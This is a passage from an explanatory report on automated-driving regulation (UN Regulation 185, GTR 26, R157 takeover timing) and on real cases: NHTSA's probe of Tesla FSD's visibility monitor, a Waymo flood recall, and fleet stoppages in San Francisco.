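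Narrowing the domain also requires the vehicle to detect when its own capabilities have degraded. If the lidar loses a third of its range and no onboard system detects the loss, the shuttle will continue at 50 km/h.

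## What do vehicle rules require, and what has happened on the road?

Before a vehicle goes on the road, regulators can ask its manufacturer to show that the vehicle detects and responds to failures like this. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules approved two documents for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Negotiators wanted the two to have the same technical requirements. Both apply to vehicles that do all the driving inside an operational design domain (ODD), which means Level 3 and above. The shuttle would therefore need approval under Regulation No. 185 in a country that applies it.

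### Are the UN rules in force?

A UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. The EU and Japan belong to this group. A global technical regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, but it still creates some pressure to act. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each signatory should start adopting all or part of the template, or state in writing why it cannot.

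GTR 26 entered the UN's register on the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before late January 2027. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to enter into force in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted, and it enters into force on the day it is adopted. The cases described below therefore all took place before the regulation applied anywhere.

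### Describing the domain and testing its edges

The rules depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a negotiator explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

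The safety case includes a description of the domain, and negotiators have discussed how detailed this should be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a proposal to clarify in the official guidance that dependencies exist between particular values of attributes as well as between attributes in general. The shuttle's developers would have to record that moderate rain is acceptable by day and unacceptable at night, not just that rain and time of day are related.

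Another proposal covers expansion into new areas. According to UNECE, a manufacturer might not have to change the domain if the new area falls within the existing limits and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if the traffic laws or local driving behaviour differ from those in which the system has been shown to work. Local conditions matter because a rain limit that works on flat land may not work in hills, as the radar calculations for Cardington suggested.

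The provisions on testing are more specific, and Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of them. The manufacturer must explain how it chose test scenarios that give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets it used to judge that coverage. In some of the scenarios, the system must have to start a fallback. Assessors then look at the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests. By Foretellix's reading, the evidence must also extend beyond the boundaries, and an assessor can reject a safety case that lacks it. Such evidence would help with the gap in the shuttle's contracts, where the sensor maker had never tested its product in fog thicker than the limit.

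Foretellix sells software for measuring this kind of coverage, so it has a reason to stress the requirement. Its claim that miles driven do not count as evidence goes further than the provision it quotes, which includes road testing as one of three sources of evidence.

None of the seven provisions that Foretellix quotes mentions measurement error, which could undermine tests near the boundary of the domain. Suppose the shuttle's developers test whether it stops outside its domain, in fog where its own sensor measures visibility at 90 m. With an error bound of 15 m, the true visibility is between 75 and 105 m, so the test may have taken place inside the domain. A test at a reading of 110 m, meant to show that the shuttle drives safely just inside its limit, may have taken place at 125 m, where driving is easier. An assessor should therefore ask who measured the visibility, and with what.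 The most convincing evidence would be a measurement from an independent instrument much more accurate than the shuttle's sensor.

### The guidance and its open questions

The forum is also preparing a guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations. It covers how to define a domain, how to structure a safety case and which events a manufacturer must report. Negotiators submitted a draft dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session that month. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could by then have been in force for several weeks, in which case the first applicants would have to work from a draft.

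Some unsettled points concern what happens at the edge of the domain. According to UNECE, negotiators compromised on the guidance about operating outside it. The text now refers to a feature's "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead of a "violation", and it attaches the domain to a feature instead of the whole driving system. A car with one feature for motorways and another for parking would therefore have two domains, and it could leave one without leaving the other.

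In September 2026, three months after the vote, the United Kingdom submitted a paper to clarify mitigated risk conditions, the state that a fallback is supposed to reach. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper's open questions, which include how to define such a condition, how to assess its risk, and what the vehicle may do afterwards. The paper's reasons for entering this state include leaving the domain, collisions, faults, a remote shutdown and a driver who fails to take over.

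Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after approval and report significant safety events. The European Commission has studied indicators that could give earlier warning than crashes do. It tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. In a random pairing of one crash with one stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). The data come from human drivers, who may get into trouble in different ways from automated vehicles. Following distance also gives little information about flooded roads or a blinded camera when no other vehicle is near.

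### Ten seconds to take over

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, is much more specific about timing. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, at up to 130 km/h since it was amended. It is a Level 3 rule, although Inside Global Tech groups it with driver assistance. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must start a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

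For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². So it must make the request at least 524 m before the exit, which is easy with a map.

For an unplanned event, such as sudden fog, the car makes the request when it detects the event and keeps driving while it waits. At a constant 130 km/h, it would travel 361 m into the fog before the stopping manoeuvre began. The regulation allows it to slow down meanwhile, which seems essential if the fog has shortened its sensors' range. Manufacturers also need a strategy for detecting weather that reduces this range and compensating for it, for example by driving more slowly, handing over or refusing to switch on.

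A fixed time is easy for an assessor to check with a stopwatch, but some drivers need longer than ten seconds.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the new rules that would instead tie the handover to the driver's state. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the system would escalate its warnings if the driver was not re-engaging, give up control gradually, and take it back if the driver was not controlling the vehicle safely. The driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls, be looking at areas relevant to driving, and have responded appropriately. If there was too little time for this, the vehicle would go straight to a mitigated risk condition instead of starting a handover.

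This would protect slow drivers better than a countdown, but it would add a second monitor to watch the driver, with its own misses and false alarms. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else could pass the gaze part of the test. None of these measures helps unless the car first detects that its operating conditions have deteriorated.

### Tesla: warnings that came late or never

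In the United States, NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars detect such conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it throughout, so the new UN rules don't cover it. A separate regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, such systems never replace the driver or take over the driver's responsibility.

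Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it also introduced a degradation detection system, a monitor in this report's terms, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the alleged defect is that this monitor fails to detect poor conditions or to warn the driver properly.

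NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes. It had counted nine by 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. One person died and one was injured in those crashes. An estimated 2.4 million cars have the system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, a common condition such as glare or something in the air reduced visibility, and the system either did not detect it or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

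The cameras that miss the vehicle ahead also provide the evidence used to judge whether they can see. Torfah and colleagues advised against this kind of dependence for their taxiing aircraft. The documents do not establish that the dependence caused the late warnings.

Tesla says it has improved the system. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In April 2025, Tesla also said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal, called direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, NHTSA still lacked information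 on when the detection update had gone out and which cars had it.

The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions, but they can't show how often it does. Calculating a rate would require the distance driven in fog and glare, which nobody has published. The count is also uncertain, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for crashes, and NHTSA believes that some went unreported. Crash reports also exclude the times when the system warned a driver in time and no crash occurred.

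### What NHTSA has asked Tesla to disclose

The agency's next step was a long list of questions, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. Many of them concern quantities that are usually missing from incident reports. For each type of poor visibility in which the system hands control back, the agency wants to know:

- how long the system takes to recognize the condition after it first comes into view
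- how long it then takes to decide whether to continue
- how long it takes to alert the driver after first detecting the condition
- how long it waits between the alert and switching itself off

These intervals make up most of the time available for a handover. Suppose the system recognizes glare after two seconds and alerts the driver one second later, and the driver first steers or brakes 2.7 seconds after that, roughly the average in the literature that Liang and colleagues reviewed. At 100 km/h, the car travels 158 m in that time. If the system takes five seconds to recognize the glare, the distance rises to 242 m. An alert one second before impact leaves only 28 m, too little for most drivers to do anything useful.

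NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in severity, it asks Tesla for the parameters at which it has measurements, such as visibility range or fog density. Any such figures would show whether anyone has linked a measurable attribute to what the cameras can do. NHTSA also asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognize at all. Even a partial answer would show what Tesla knows about the conditions its monitor fails to detect.

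The letter covers any crash in which FSD was active at any point from 15 seconds before the crash until the end of it, so a crash still counts if FSD switched itself off two seconds before impact. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, so darkness that headlights can overcome, or rain that wipers can remove, may not qualify. Deciding whether visibility was reduced requires judgement about each crash.

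The letter also requests monthly mileage since July 2024 for each driving mode and model. This would supply a denominator for FSD as a whole but not for its use in fog or glare, because the letter does not request mileage by visibility. To compare FSD with human drivers in poor conditions, investigators would need to know how far each had driven in those conditions.

### Waymo: a vehicle that detected the water

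On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's robotaxis operate without a driver, so there was nobody to warn. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report defines the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, a vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water. Driving into it can cause a loss of control.

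The monitor worked at least in part here, and the weakness was in the response. A finding that water is "potentially" impassable leaves open whether the vehicle can cross it, and slowing down is often a good first reaction to that doubt. With one second to react and braking of 3 m/s², a vehicle needs about 71 m to stop from 40 mph but only 22 m from 20 mph. At the lower speed, it can get closer to the water, collect better sensor data and still stop in time. But this helps only if the vehicle does stop when the doubt remains. A lower speed makes a collision with a pedestrian less severe, but it offers much less protection in deep water, where a vehicle can lose grip or power at any speed.

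The report does not give the vehicle's estimated probability of deep water, the threshold for stopping, the distance at which it detected the flood or its speed when it entered the water. Outsiders therefore can't tell which part of the decision was wrong. The loss rule allows a vehicle to continue if the risk is low enough. Even a good flood detector produces mostly false alarms when floods are rare, so a vehicle that stopped for every alarm would usually stop needlessly. Waymo might have set the threshold too high, underestimated the harm, or relied on a poor estimate of depth, and each error would need a different correction.

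On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later and filed the report on 6 May. The recall covers 3,791 driving systems, an estimated 100% of which are affected because all of the vehicles had the same software. The report's chronology describes only one of them encountering a flood. No vehicle had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the interim remedy. It was still developing the final remedy in May.

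The interim remedy replaces water depth, which the vehicle judges badly, with conditions that the operator can check before a trip. These conditions are a proxy for flooding and work like a guard band in time and place. They exclude many dry roads along with the flooded ones, as the shuttle's temperature limit did with black ice, and the report gives no figures for the lost service. They can also miss a flood, because a burst water main on a dry day could flood a road that neither the weather nor the map had excluded. The vehicle would then depend on the same response as before.

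### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping more readily creates a problem that appears only when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo later said that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some vehicles stood in the road waiting for an answer while traffic collected behind them. Waymo suspended the service.

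The requests were a reasonable way to settle doubtful cases one at a time. Suppose 20 remote workers each need one minute per request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. With 300 requests in an ordinary hour, few vehicles wait. If a power cut raises this to 1,800, the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Each vehicle is following the same sensible rule as before, but the system fails because they all become uncertain at the same time for the same reason.

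The figure of 7,000 is unusual because it gives a denominator for one rare condition. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of vehicles that waited too long. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests for human checks. This shortens the queue but leaves more decisions unchecked by a human, which is safe only if the vehicles' decisions were usually right when they requested a check.

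Flooding caused a similar problem in San Francisco in November 2026, when stopped robotaxis blocked traffic and the service paused. In April, the fault had been that vehicles did not stop for water. The two events do not prove that Waymo overcorrected, because the vehicles in November may have detected water, reached a newly excluded area or met stationary traffic. But they show why the loss from an unnecessary stop can't be a fixed number for each vehicle, because one stationary robotaxi delays a few people, while 50 in the same district can hold up buses and fire engines.

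Remote help is among the subjects that negotiators left for later. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that European rules already in force require a vehicle to have cameras showing its interior and surroundings if a remote operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept. Cameras do not help a vehicle that is waiting behind hundreds of others for an operator. A British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, addresses this problem more directly. It separates remote assistance, in which a person only provides information, from remote driving, and raises the possibility of new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when the support it expects does not arrive. An assessor could test this by withholding responses from a whole group of vehicles at once and observing where they stop.
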